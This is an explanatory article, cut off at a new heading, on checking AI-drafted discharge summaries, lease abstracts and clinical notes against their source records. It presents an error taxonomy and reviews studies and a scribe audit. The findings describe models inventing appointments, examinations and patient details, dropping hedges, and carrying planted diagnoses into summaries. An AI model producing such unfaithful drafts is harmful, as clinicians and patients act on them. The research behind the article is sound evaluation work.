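# Human review of AI-drafted clinical and legal documents that contradict their source records

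## What does it mean for a draft to contradict its source?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write first drafts of many professional documents. They can summarise a patient's stay for a hospital doctor, reduce a long lease to a page of key terms for a property lawyer, or write up the testing of a bank's credit models. The model works from existing material, the source record, and a professional has to check the AI draft before signing or approving it. A misstatement is anything in the draft that the source record contradicts or does not support. Misstatements can be hard to notice because they are often as well written as the sentences around them.

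### Three documents and the people who rely on them

A discharge summary is the account of a hospital stay that goes to whoever looks after the patient next. The US rule on hospital records, *42 CFR 482.24*, requires the summary to cover the outcome of the stay, where the patient went afterwards and the provisions for follow-up. A ward doctor usually writes it, often a very junior one, and the 2012 study *Quality of discharge summaries prepared by first year internal medicine residents* examines summaries of this kind. The source record is the chart, meaning the orders, nursing notes, medication records, laboratory and radiology reports and vital signs from the stay. The physician responsible for the patient signs or co-signs the summary. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that oversees US hospitals in the Medicare programme, treats a signature as more than a formality.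 Its *Revised Appendix A, "Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals"* (2009) requires hospitals to have a method that makes each author take a specific action to verify that the entry is accurate.

The main reader of a hospital discharge summary is the patient's family doctor, or GP, who treats it largely as a list of things to do. Klepacz, Long and colleagues (2026), in *General practice follow-up after hospital discharge in older adults*, reviewed the records of 263 patients aged 65 or over at seven English practices. The summaries for 160 of these patients contained requests for the practice to act, 551 in all. Of these, 384 were changes to medication, including 76 requests to stop a drug. The practices left 50 requests undone without a recorded explanation, and only 2 of those were requests to stop a drug. GPs therefore carry out most of what a summary requests, and they often have little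 to check it against. The GPs whom Weetman, Dale and colleagues (2020) interviewed for *GP perspectives on hospital discharge letters* wanted test results written out in the letter because whether they could open the hospital's own results depended on where they worked.

A contract abstract is a short structured record of an agreement's main terms, made so that people don't have to read the original. A lawyer, paralegal or outside abstracting firm prepares it from the agreement and its amendments. It usually isn't formally signed, but somebody approves it before it goes into a database or deal file. *From Rent to Rights* (2025), by two property lawyers at the US firm Holland & Knight, describes the lease abstract as a way for business and legal teams to assess terms and risks without reading the full agreement. It lists what an abstract contains, including the parties, rent calculations,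 events of default, use restrictions and approval rights. Software already produces first drafts. Thomson Reuters' *Create a lease agreement abstract* describes a tool that takes a lease and a template and returns a draft table.

Lenders, owners and property managers make decisions from lease abstracts. CommercialSearch's *The Art of Abstracting* describes one such decision. A tenant's lease has an exclusive-use clause, which bars the owner from letting nearby space to certain businesses and allows the tenant to terminate if the owner does so. The abstract omits the termination right. Unaware of it, the owner signs a lease with a prohibited business, and the first tenant terminates and stops paying rent.

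In banking, the word "model" has an older meaning. In April 2026 guidance, US regulators define it as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. A typical example is a formula for the chance that a borrower will default. A model-risk memo is a bank's written assessment of whether such a model is sound and fit for its use. A validator from outside the team that built the model normally writes it. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes this work as "effective challenge" by experts with enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get changes made. The source record consists of the developers' documentation, test results, comparisons of past predictions with actual outcomes, and monitoring reports. A head of validation or a committee typically signs off on the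 memo.

Managers then use the model within the limits the memo sets. Internal auditors also rely on the memo, because under the guidance they would generally judge whether the bank's practices are rigorous rather than repeat the validation. The guidance does not cover the language model that drafts the memo. The OCC, which regulates national banks, announced the guidance in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that places generative AI outside its scope.

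### How drafts go wrong

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software gives it the record, or the parts of the record that a search step has selected, with an instruction such as "write a discharge summary". From this text the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software adds one of the likelier tokens to the text and repeats the calculation until the draft is complete. No step in this process checks the finished sentences against the record. The probabilities depend on both the record and the many other documents the model was trained on, so where the record lacks a detail or departs from the usual pattern, the draft can end up with what such documents normally contain. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) shows the influence of training almost on its own. The researchers gave models only a contract's title, told them that the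 contract was missing because of a user's mistake, and asked them to infer the answers to questions about it. The answers seemed to follow general expectations of such contracts, and accuracy fell to barely above chance for one artist's contract that differed from the normal brokerage deal. Shortening a record adds another difficulty, because most of the text must be cut. In the hospital data that Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues (2025) used for *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, discharge summaries averaged 1,437 tokens, and the patient instructions that doctors had written to go with them averaged 176, about an eighth. A condition such as "only after review" is just a few tokens long, and the sentence is still grammatical without it.

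A draft can depart from its source record in five ways. An *altered fact* is a detail in the record that the draft changes, such as a dose, a rent or a test result. An *unsupported addition* has no basis in the record, and many studies call it a hallucination or a confabulation. An *omission* leaves out a fact that is in the record and matters to the reader. *Wrong attribution* keeps the fact but assigns it to the wrong person, date or party, as when the landlord's duty to repair the roof becomes the tenant's. A *lost qualification* drops a hedge, condition, exception or negation, so that "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia".

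Researchers classify these errors differently. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a 2026 study of summaries for newborns in intensive care, uses the categories omission, unsupported assertion and contradiction, and counts a contradiction only where chart and summary both address an item and conflict. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, from 2025, sorts errors into inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions. A scoping review of September 2026, *Large language models in healthcare*, treats misattribution as a separate class. None of the three has a separate category for qualifications that a draft drops from its source, so an evaluator has to count them as inaccuracies or omissions, which is one reason to be careful when comparing error counts across studies. Dropped qualifications seem worth a separate category,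 because every word of a sentence that is missing one can still come from the record.

Omission is the class that depends most on judgement, because any summary leaves out nearly everything and only some of what it leaves out matters. *A Short Survey of Viewing Large Language Models in Legal Aspect* (2023) notes that a case summary may need the facts and the holding, while a contract summary may need the obligations and exceptions, so no single checklist of what to preserve will work for both. In medicine, an omission may do as much harm as a fabricated fact. The scoping review gives the example of a missing contraindication, which is a reason why a patient must not have a certain treatment.

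### Faithful and true

All five classes concern faithfulness, which is the agreement between the draft and its record and is separate from truth. If a nurse enters the wrong weight for a patient and the draft repeats it, the draft is faithful even though the weight is wrong. If a model adds that a patient smokes and the chart doesn't mention smoking, the draft is unfaithful even if the patient does smoke.

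*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), a study of one-sentence summaries of news articles, separates intrinsic hallucinations, which distort information in the article, from extrinsic ones, which add information that a reader could not infer from it. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, but the rest were correct even though the article did not support them. The distinction still applies to current models, but the percentage should not be carried over to them because the models in the study are long out of date.

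Whether a draft that matches its source is also true depends on the document. A draft that matches a contract is usually right about what the parties owe each other, because the contract's wording largely settles that, although amendments and side letters can change it. A medical chart is only someone's report about a patient, and a file of test results may rest on bad data, so a draft can match either and still be wrong. Records can also contain inconsistencies. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* (Pelizzari, Savardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study under way in Brescia in which a system receives both the written discharge report and a transcript of the doctor's conversation with the patient, and flags inconsistencies between the two. A draft that repeats one version and leaves out the other agrees with part of its record but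 omits something the reader would want to know.

A reviewer with the record open can judge whether a draft is faithful to it, but may have to go back to the patient or repeat a test to judge whether the draft is true. An addition that the record doesn't support is an error even if it turns out to be correct, because nobody who signs the draft has grounds for it.

### An invented example

In this invented case, a woman of 74 takes apixaban, a blood thinner, because atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, puts her at risk of a stroke. She comes into hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer. On day 3 the ward doctor writes in the chart: "Stop apixaban today. Restart only after gastroenterology review." She goes home on day 6 with no such review noted in the chart. Each sentence below might appear in an AI draft of her discharge summary, and her GP sees only the draft.

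| Class of error | Sentence in the draft | What the GP would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Altered fact | "On day 3 we reduced her apixaban, pending gastroenterology review." | Prescribe a lower dose of a drug that she should not be taking |
| Unsupported addition | "We stopped apixaban on day 3, and the gastroenterologist cleared her to restart before she went home." | Restart it at once, taking the condition as met |
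| Omission | "She was taking apixaban for atrial fibrillation when she came in with a bleeding ulcer, and she went home stable on day 6." | Leave apixaban on her repeat prescription |
| Wrong attribution | "We stopped apixaban on day 3; she is to restart it only after review by her GP." | Examine her and restart it, without the specialist |
| Lost qualification | "We stopped apixaban on day 3, and she is to restart it." | Restart it at the next appointment |

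In every row, she may end up on a blood thinner before a specialist has looked at the ulcer. A draft that kept the order to stop the drug but dropped the plan to restart it could instead leave her without protection against a stroke for months.

A GP might notice the omission, because a bleeding ulcer and a blood thinner are a dangerous combination, and a careful doctor might ring the ward. But one of the GPs in the study by Weetman and colleagues presumed that a blank box for GP actions meant there was nothing to do. The lost qualification gives a GP even less reason to ring, since the instruction looks complete without it. General wariness is not much help here. Swedish GPs in *Drugs, distrust and dialogue*, a 2018 focus-group study, expressed widespread distrust of discharge summaries but still used them to update their medication lists. Such an error is also realistic with blood thinners.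 *Integrated management of acute pulmonary embolism and the post-pulmonary embolism syndrome*, a 2026 review about blood clots in the lung, reports from clinical experience that the most preventable errors with these drugs occur at transitions of care. It calls for every discharge document to give the drug, the dose, the date of any dose change and a named clinician responsible for follow-up.

### Surface checks and source checks

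A reviewer can check these sentences in two ways. A surface check means reading or scoring the draft for clarity, completeness of form and plausibility without opening the source record. A source check means comparing a statement in the draft with the passage of the record that should support it. The sentences in the table are clear and medically plausible, and four of them address the drug that matters most. Those four would probably pass a surface check, and the fifth might well pass too.

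Scoring a draft by computer can also be a surface check. Alqahtani and colleagues evaluated 3,621 machine-written sets of discharge instructions by measuring their similarity to physicians' instructions, mostly through shared words and phrases. Such a measure has trouble detecting a lost qualification. The last sentence in the table should read "We stopped apixaban on day 3, and she is to restart it only after gastroenterology review". All twelve words of the faulty sentence appear in this correct version, in the same order. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* found that two common similarity scores tracked faithfulness less well than a measure of whether the source document entails the summary. The entailment measure comes closer to a source check.

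The work needed to check a draft against its source depends on the class of error. A reviewer who can find the day 3 entry can confirm the altered fact, the wrong attribution or the lost qualification in seconds. No such passage exists for the unsupported addition, so the reviewer has to search the chart to confirm that it contains no gastroenterology note. An omission leaves no statement in the draft to check, so the reviewer must start from the record and look for what the draft is missing.

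Finding the right source passage is a large part of the work of checking a draft. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026), a study of software that extracts contract terms, says a reviewer's task includes keeping enough source context with each term for someone to verify it. Without that context, checking one line of a lease abstract can mean rereading the lease. *Large language models in healthcare* warns that verification can offset the time saved by machine drafting. A busy reviewer therefore has a practical reason to settle for a superficial check, even without automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

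## What do AI-drafted discharge summaries get wrong?

Researchers who have compared AI-drafted discharge summaries with hospital notes usually find more omissions than altered facts or unsupported additions. It is less clear how much this matters, because doctors' own summaries also contain plenty of errors, and in some of the studies the people judging the drafts never opened the record.

### Drafts from the models of 2023 and 2024

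*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), is the most careful comparison. Researchers took 100 hospital stays from 2019 to 2022 and had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, write the narrative part of each discharge summary from the notes. Twenty-two senior physicians rated these narratives beside the ones the patients' own doctors had written, without knowing which was which. Fourteen of the 22, all hospital doctors, also looked for errors, and two of them independently checked each pair against the full set of notes. They therefore checked the physician-written narratives for errors in the same way as the AI-written ones, instead of treating them as the correct version.

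The AI narratives averaged 2.91 errors each, compared with 1.82 for the physician narratives. Omissions made up most of the gap, averaging 1.75 per AI narrative and 0.86 per physician narrative. Inaccuracies averaged 0.93 and 0.65, respectively. Unsupported additions were rare in both. The physicians had slightly more of them (0.31 against 0.23), though chance could explain a difference that small. Another possible explanation is that doctors know things that nobody put in the notes.

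The reviewers also scored each error for potential harm on a scale from 0 (none) to 7 (death), where 4 means possible permanent harm. Errors averaged 1.35 in the AI narratives and 1.34 in the physicians'. Six AI errors and five physician errors scored 4 or more, and ten of those eleven were omissions. However, these were fairly easy admissions, since the researchers included only stays of three to six days under a single service, with notes short enough for the model to process at once.

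UCSF researchers also tested an even simpler task, summarizing emergency visits. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 each summarized a single doctor's note, typically about 800 words long, for each of 100 patients who had gone home. The researchers told the models to include only information from the note. Two trainee emergency doctors checked each summary section by section and found no errors in 33 of GPT-4's summaries and 10 of GPT-3.5's.

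The type of error varied by section. GPT-4 most often left something out of the physical examination (20% of summaries) or the history of the complaint that brought the patient in (10%). Missing findings included a cut, a heart murmur and a patient's sleepiness. GPT-4 made few inaccurate statements, and the plan had the most, with four. Most of its unsupported additions were in the plan or the section for other events during the visit.

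The reviewers' comments on GPT-4 list 48 unsupported additions. Fifteen of them arose because privacy software had blanked out parts of the notes and GPT-4 filled in the blanks. A hospital running the model on its own charts would not have these blanks. In one case, GPT-4 gave a patient with a migraine a diagnosis of vertigo, probably from a stroke, and this error received the highest harm score in the study, a 6. Of the other 33 additions, 27 concerned next steps: specialist appointments that nobody had arranged, advice on when to come back, and instructions to continue medicines. Much of this is standard discharge advice, which fits the tendency of language models to fill gaps with what usually appears there.

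In *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, Ganzinger, Kunz and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3, an openly available model from Meta, structured data from 25 pancreatic surgery patients in Heidelberg. The German summaries it produced averaged 2.84 mistakes each, but this includes spelling and grammar errors, so the figure isn't comparable to the 2.91 from San Francisco. The model got the patient's age wrong in a third of the summaries, sometimes by several years. In half of them, it gave the date of first diagnosis as the date of the patient's first visit to the clinic. The data didn't include the date of that visit, and when the researchers added it, the model used it correctly.

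The Heidelberg summaries were also thin, with accounts of treatment and recovery that averaged 886 characters, against 2,047 in the doctors' versions. The model did not cause all of this difference, because some of what the doctors wrote was not in the structured data. When the researchers checked ten of the doctors' summaries, only about 54% of the text had a counterpart there.

All of these models are now outdated. Their results still show what kinds of error occur, but 2.91 errors per narrative is not a reliable estimate of what a hospital can expect in 2026.

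### Newer models

Newer results look better, though the checking is often less strict. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) tested a tool from Epic, which makes the hospital's record software, at a university hospital in Groningen in April 2025. The tool used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Eight clinicians judged 292 pairs of summaries from 16 departments, with two clinicians per pair, without knowing which summary was AI-generated.

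The AI drafts and the physicians' summaries both had a median score of 5 out of 5 for correctness. The drafts scored lower for completeness (4.5 against 5) and higher for conciseness. They averaged 124 words, compared with 204 for the physicians' summaries. Both raters would have trusted 85.3% of the drafts for routine use, compared with 95.5% of the physicians' summaries. They both rejected nine drafts and none of the physicians' summaries. Twenty drafts scored 2 or less for completeness. Ten of these lacked the clinical course, the main purpose of a discharge summary, and nine lacked the management plan.

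The raters reported no hallucinations, but they did not have access to the full record, so they could notice a wrong dose only if the physician's summary gave the right one. Mehri and colleagues reply that GPs also read summaries without the full record. That is a reasonable defence of the trust ratings, which measure how a reader reacts, but it does little to support the correctness scores. I would not take a median of 5 as evidence that the drafts matched their charts.

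GPT-4o looks less impressive when raters can compare its summaries with the source. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 clinicians in Flanders compared summaries of 30 discharge letters with the letters themselves. The letters came from real records that a physician had altered to protect patients' identities. The clinicians answered 33 questions about the content of each summary, such as whether the admission date was right, and 78% of the answers were favourable. Missing information was the most common fault in every section. The medication section did worst and had the most unsupported additions. Clinicians also agreed least about this section, which is a problem because medication is what GPs most often have to act on. Even so, nearly 70% of the overall ratings were "good" or "very good".

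The newest of the hospital studies is a Stanford pilot that started in August 2025 and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the system wrote a first draft from the admission note and the latest note, revised it against the remaining notes in date order, and added citations to reduce hallucinations. Over ten weeks it produced 1,274 daily drafts for 11 hospital physicians and covered 384 discharges. The physicians used its text in 57% of those discharges. They also gave feedback on 100 summaries, which allows a rough comparison with the emergency study.

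| Study | Model | Summaries with an omission | Summaries with an inaccuracy | Summaries with an unsupported addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* | GPT-3.5 | 50% | 36% | 64% |
| *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* | GPT-4 | 47% | 10% | 42% |
| Stanford pilot, reported by TechTarget | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 20% | 2% |

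The fall in unsupported additions from 42% to 2% is probably partly real progress. The blanked-out text inflated the earlier figure, and the Stanford system had several rounds of cross-checking that the emergency study lacked. Reviewers in San Francisco also assessed ten aspects of every visit, while busy physicians at Stanford commented on drafts for their own patients. Inaccuracies were more frequent at Stanford than with GPT-4, perhaps because a model has more to get wrong in a whole hospital stay than in a single note. Omissions were the most common error at Stanford and inventions a distant third, which matches most of the older work.

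### The mistakes that recur

Some errors misstate how serious a condition is. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected doctors' comments on 147 chart summaries at UC San Diego. The tool used the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, to summarize earlier notes for a doctor about to see the patient. One doctor commented that a cardiology note recorded severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, but that the summary had "moderate". (The article's discussion reverses the two words, but the doctor's comment is the more direct evidence.) A reader without the cardiology note would have no reason to question either word, and the difference can decide whether a patient needs a new valve.

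Others give a false reason for something that did happen. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, had GPT-4 and GPs summarise 70 invented GP records. One AI summary attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to "worsening control". In the record, the doctor raised the metformin dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat blood test had not yet been done. A reviewer who checked only the drug and the dose would have missed the error, and the next doctor would then believe that the patient's diabetes was getting worse. One of the Heidelberg summaries similarly presents the routine removal of a surgical drain during recovery as treatment for a leak of lymph fluid.

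Models also make mistakes about time, and the wrong ages in Heidelberg are the simplest case. Mistakes are harder to notice when a draft reports something that was true earlier in the record but later changed. Another Heidelberg summary mentions changes to a patient's blood-pressure medication but omits that the doctors later stopped it because the patient could not tolerate it. Two of GPT-4's emergency summaries gave an interim plan as the final one. In one of these, the plan was to wait for blood results and psychiatric advice. That was the plan at a change of shift, but the final plan was that the patient was safe to go home. Each of these statements has a source passage, and a reviewer who stops reading there will approve it.

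AI-drafted discharge summaries tend to leave out diagnostic uncertainty. The Stanford study, as quoted by TechTarget, sorted the missing content into three groups: uncertainty about the diagnosis or competing diagnoses, discharge plans for stable long-term conditions, and details that the draft mentioned but should have stressed. The study counts the first group as omissions, although they are largely lost qualifications. A GP who receives one firm diagnosis when the ward was considering two may not look for the second.

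Whether a summary should include plans for stable conditions is more debatable. If nothing has changed, the GP probably knows the plan already, and repeating everything would make new information harder to find. But details that look like background can matter. One of the San Diego doctors noted that a summary had left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although it was in a note the tool had read.

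The most worrying case in the Stanford pilot also involved missing context. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes a draft that recorded a patient's move from intravenous to oral antibiotics. The draft did not mention that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment, or that the oral drug was meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. The physician rated this as likely to cause moderate harm, but independent reviewers decided that it posed no risk. Still, a GP could easily mistake the tablets for the last part of the treatment and stop them too soon.

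These models do not inevitably leave things out. In Shemtob and colleagues' study, raters thought the AI summaries were less likely than the GPs' to omit something important. But only 40.5% of ratings agreed that an AI summary was free of superfluous information, compared with 91.9% for the GPs' summaries. Each record covered just ten consultations, so the model had much less to leave out than it would with a hospital chart.

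### What a doctor's rating can show

The Stanford figures come from physicians rating drafts about their own patients. These physicians know things that no outside reviewer could, such as a change to the plan on the morning of discharge that nobody has written down yet. They can also judge whether a draft is worth starting from, and they used the text in more than half of discharges, which suggests that it often was.

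The reviewing physicians are less well placed to say how many errors there are. The study concluded that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review", but its count includes only omissions that a physician identified. Any they overlooked would be missing from the 25%. Familiarity with the patient may make omissions easier to overlook, because the physician can fill in the gap from memory and the GP can't. The harm ratings have the same limitation. Stanford University reports that physicians saw no potential for harm in 88 summaries and mild potential in 21, but these add up to 109 and the physicians rated only 100, so at least the second number should be treated with caution.

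Physicians' ratings of a tool can differ widely from measurements. In the same pilot, more than 65% of the physicians thought the tool saved them time, and nearly a third put the saving above 15 minutes per summary, but the measured average was 2.9 minutes.

Reviewers can also mark AI summaries down for errors that aren't there. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 heart surgeons to rate ten AI summaries, each shown beside the note written by the patient's doctor. Of the 150 ratings for correctness, 35 were a 1 or a 2 out of 5. In 26 of those 35, the surgeons objected mainly to what looked like a wrong postoperative day (the number of days since the operation). The researchers then checked every postoperative day against the dates in the record and found errors in four of the ten doctors' notes but none in the AI summaries.

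The surgeons had apparently assumed the doctor's note was correct and marked the draft down for disagreeing with it. When Gao and colleagues ran an automated screen over all 4,538 doctors' notes in their collection, it flagged 288, or about 6%, for a possible error in the postoperative day. Nobody confirmed every flagged note by hand. The software that wrote the summaries had reorganised each chart into a timeline before the model saw it, which probably explains why the model did well on the postoperative day.

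Blinding only partly protects against bias, because raters can often tell who wrote a summary. When Shemtob and colleagues asked raters to guess who had written each summary, the raters were right 89.8% of the time. If the raters in San Francisco and Groningen could tell as easily, their opinion of AI may have raised or lowered the scores they gave.

### Comparable quality, or more errors to act on?

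The UCSF results fit both descriptions. In the AI's favour, physicians rated the overall quality of the AI and physician narratives almost equally (3.67 and 3.77 out of 5) and did not clearly prefer either. Potential harm was low for both. The AI narratives were also raw drafts, while the physicians' were finished documents, which arguably put the AI at a disadvantage. Shemtob and colleagues similarly found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians'.

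On the unfavourable reading, the AI narratives had 60% more errors, and each error was about as harmful as a physician's. Reviewers scored the potential harm of a whole narrative at 0.84 on average for AI and 0.36 for physicians. Both averages are below 1, the level for mild distress or inconvenience, but they would also be low if most errors were trivial and a few were serious. One group had six serious errors and the other had five, so 100 admissions are too few to show whether AI makes more of them. The scores are also only estimates of potential harm, because nobody followed the patients to check whether they were harmed.

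I find the unfavourable reading more useful for someone who has to sign a draft. GPs act on single lines of a summary, and the English practices that Klepacz and colleagues studied carried out most of what hospitals asked of them. An invented appointment or a superseded plan can therefore cause harm even if the summary is otherwise excellent. These studies scored the drafts before anyone had edited them, so they didn't measure what matters most, which is whether the signing doctor removes the extra errors.

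### Charts that already contain AI text

The charts in the two San Francisco studies date from 2023 or earlier, when people wrote nearly all clinical notes. That is changing, partly because of ambient scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note from it. A model may now draft a discharge summary from notes that another model wrote.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested how AI text in a patient's chart affects AI-drafted discharge summaries. They added AI text in two ways to the charts of 300 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public research database that predates language models. Then they had other models write the hospital-course section of the discharge summary from the altered charts.

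The first experiment tested note bloat, the tendency of charts to fill up with repetition. The researchers added AI-written summaries of earlier notes until these made up between 5% and 50% of the chart. For comparison, they padded copies of the same charts to the same length with text copied from the human notes or with boilerplate. The AI summaries made the resulting hospital courses worse, and more so as their share grew, while the copied text and boilerplate made little difference. When AI summaries filled half the chart, another language model rated accuracy 0.47 points lower than with copied text, on a scale from 1 to 5.

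The drop in quality was modest, about half as large as the variation between runs of the model, but a measure of similarity to the doctor's own text fell for all seven models tested. Rewording copied notes with AI had almost no effect, so the cause seems to be the content of the AI summaries, not their wording. Because the grading compared each result with the doctor's original hospital course, a claim that counted against the model could still have had support somewhere in the chart.

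In the second experiment, which is more directly about misstatements, Liu and colleagues planted a diagnosis that the chart did not contain. A model first reworded one passage of a note without changing its meaning, to create a control version. It then added the new diagnosis to the reworded passage as a possibility, using terms such as "suspected" or "not excluded". A second model summarized each version. The researchers counted the planted diagnosis as carried over only if it appeared in the summary of the altered chart but not in that of the control.

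The main model, a mid-sized version of Google's Gemma 4, carried over into its summaries 24.6% of the planted diagnoses that commonly go with the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do, a difference that could be due to chance. Five other models carried over 5.8% to 31.2% of the related diagnoses and 2.5% to 23.9% of the unrelated ones. The two models rated most accurate on the original charts carried over the most, perhaps because a model that picks up more of a chart also picks up more of its errors. When a different model wrote the planted text, the main model's rates fell to 10.2% and 8.3%, possibly because those insertions were shorter.

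Almost every planted diagnosis that appeared in a summary was still described as only a possibility. The models had followed their instructions to add nothing and keep every hedge, so their summaries accurately reflected a chart that was wrong. Checking a summary against the chart would not catch this error, because the reviewer would find the suspected diagnosis there and approve the sentence. Scores for the summaries' overall quality barely changed either.

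The percentages need some caution. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses were unsupported. Most of the others seemed reasonable given the rest of the chart. Seven of the 14 had reached the summary, and he judged that five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The researchers had chosen the sample so that the diagnosis reached the summary in half the cases, so seven out of 14 is not an estimate of how often this happens. About 95% of the planted text used the formal title from a diagnosis code, which is not how doctors usually write. The study tested models that a hospital could run on its own computers, and the strongest commercial models might behave differently.

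The experiment also covered only one round. In a hospital, the finished summary goes into the chart too, so a "possible" diagnosis that nobody ever considered would appear there twice, the second time in a document signed by a doctor.

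## Why do published error rates for clinical notes differ so much?

Ambient scribes now write some of the notes that discharge summaries draw on, and researchers have audited these notes more than any other kind of AI draft. The results are hard to reconcile. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of AI summaries of medical text, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some systems are better than others, but the rates also depend on what researchers count as an error, who does the counting and what they divide the number of errors by. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how much their own method affected their result and found a very large effect.

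### An audit of three scribes

In August 2026 Fox and colleagues reported on three commercial scribes that had written up the same 142 consultations. No real patients took part. Fifty-seven of the consultations were recordings of UK primary-care clinicians with actors, and 45 were simulated American clinic visits. The researchers wrote the other 40 themselves and put traps for the software into 30 of them. One scribe wrote two notes per consultation, in different formats, and there were 565 notes in all.

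Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, searched every note for errors in twelve passes. Eleven passes each covered one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or a missing fact, and the twelfth covered anything else. This produced 13,678 candidate errors. The researchers then dropped the candidates that the model had rated as unimportant, which left 5,898. Finally, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each judged every remaining candidate against the full note and transcript. Both were told to reject a candidate if rejecting it was at all defensible. When the two disagreed, a third model decided.

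Verification confirmed about one in ten candidate errors, 618 in total, in 177 notes (31.3%). The 618 include many duplicates because several passes could find the same error, and one estimate is that about 265 are distinct. Duplicates don't affect the share of notes with errors, because each note counts once however many errors it contains.

The same three products would have had a headline rate other than 31.3% if the researchers had chosen a different mix of consultations. Of the notes from the UK recordings, 43.4% had a verified error, compared with 13.5% of the notes from ten consultations written by a researcher who did not know about the traps.

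### What the scribes got wrong

The largest group of errors, 111 of the 618, concerned allergies and medication. A clinician told one patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose. Another note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for period pain. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question is inaudible on the recording. The note records a definite allergy to aspirin, which might lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

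Another 93 errors were invented names or sexes. One note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. The researchers had not given the scribes a patient record, and a scribe with access to one would probably not have to guess. Without the invented identities and a similar group of invented dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. Even with a record, a scribe that fills gaps with specific details instead of marking them as unknown could still make errors wherever a recording is unclear.

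Two of the scribes also recorded physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. In one call, the clinician says they would normally examine the patient at this point but can't, yet the note has an examination section describing the patient's rash. A later reader would think a clinician had seen the rash, when the patient had only described it. There were 42 errors of this kind, from ten consultations.

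Notes sometimes recorded plans as completed actions. One recorded a heart tracing as done that day when the patient still had to book it, and another recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately withdrew it and chose a brace instead. Two scribes recorded the splint as applied. All the examples of a withdrawn treatment come from this consultation, so they don't show how common the error is.

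### The same notes under another instruction

Fox and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5 judge the 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes again. They changed only the instruction, keeping the same model, notes, transcripts and settings. They now asked the model to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable.

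Claude Opus 5 accepted 121 candidates (9.3%) under the strict instruction and 1,023 (79.0%) under the lenient one, including all 121 it had already accepted.

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

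The same scribes therefore made errors in about a quarter of their notes or in nearly all of them, depending on the instruction. The choice of model matters too. GPT-5.5 on its own would have found errors in more than half the notes under the same strict instruction. The comparison between scribes also depended on the instruction. Under the strict one, candidate errors from the worst-scoring scribe were four and a half times as likely to survive as those from the best. Under the lenient one, the ratio fell to 1.2, and two of the scribes switched places in the ranking.

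The strict instruction mostly favoured errors that are easy to prove, so the strict figure leaves out some serious errors as well as trivial ones. Across the full audit, the models accepted 32.2% of the candidates about wrong doses and other values, 6.1% of the omissions and 4.5% of the cases where a plan or possibility appeared as done or definite. A missing allergy or an antibiotic that nobody prescribed can do as much harm as a wrong dose, but it is easier to argue about whether the note had to mention the allergy or what the clinician meant about the antibiotic.

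Fox and colleagues summarise similar effects reported by two research teams at companies that sell AI scribes. Vachhani and colleagues (2026) found that the share of notes with a hallucination fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when they counted clinically reasonable inferences as supported. In Bergman and colleagues (2026), an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. The software may have raised false alarms, the clinicians may have missed errors, or both.

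### Clinicians don't settle the question

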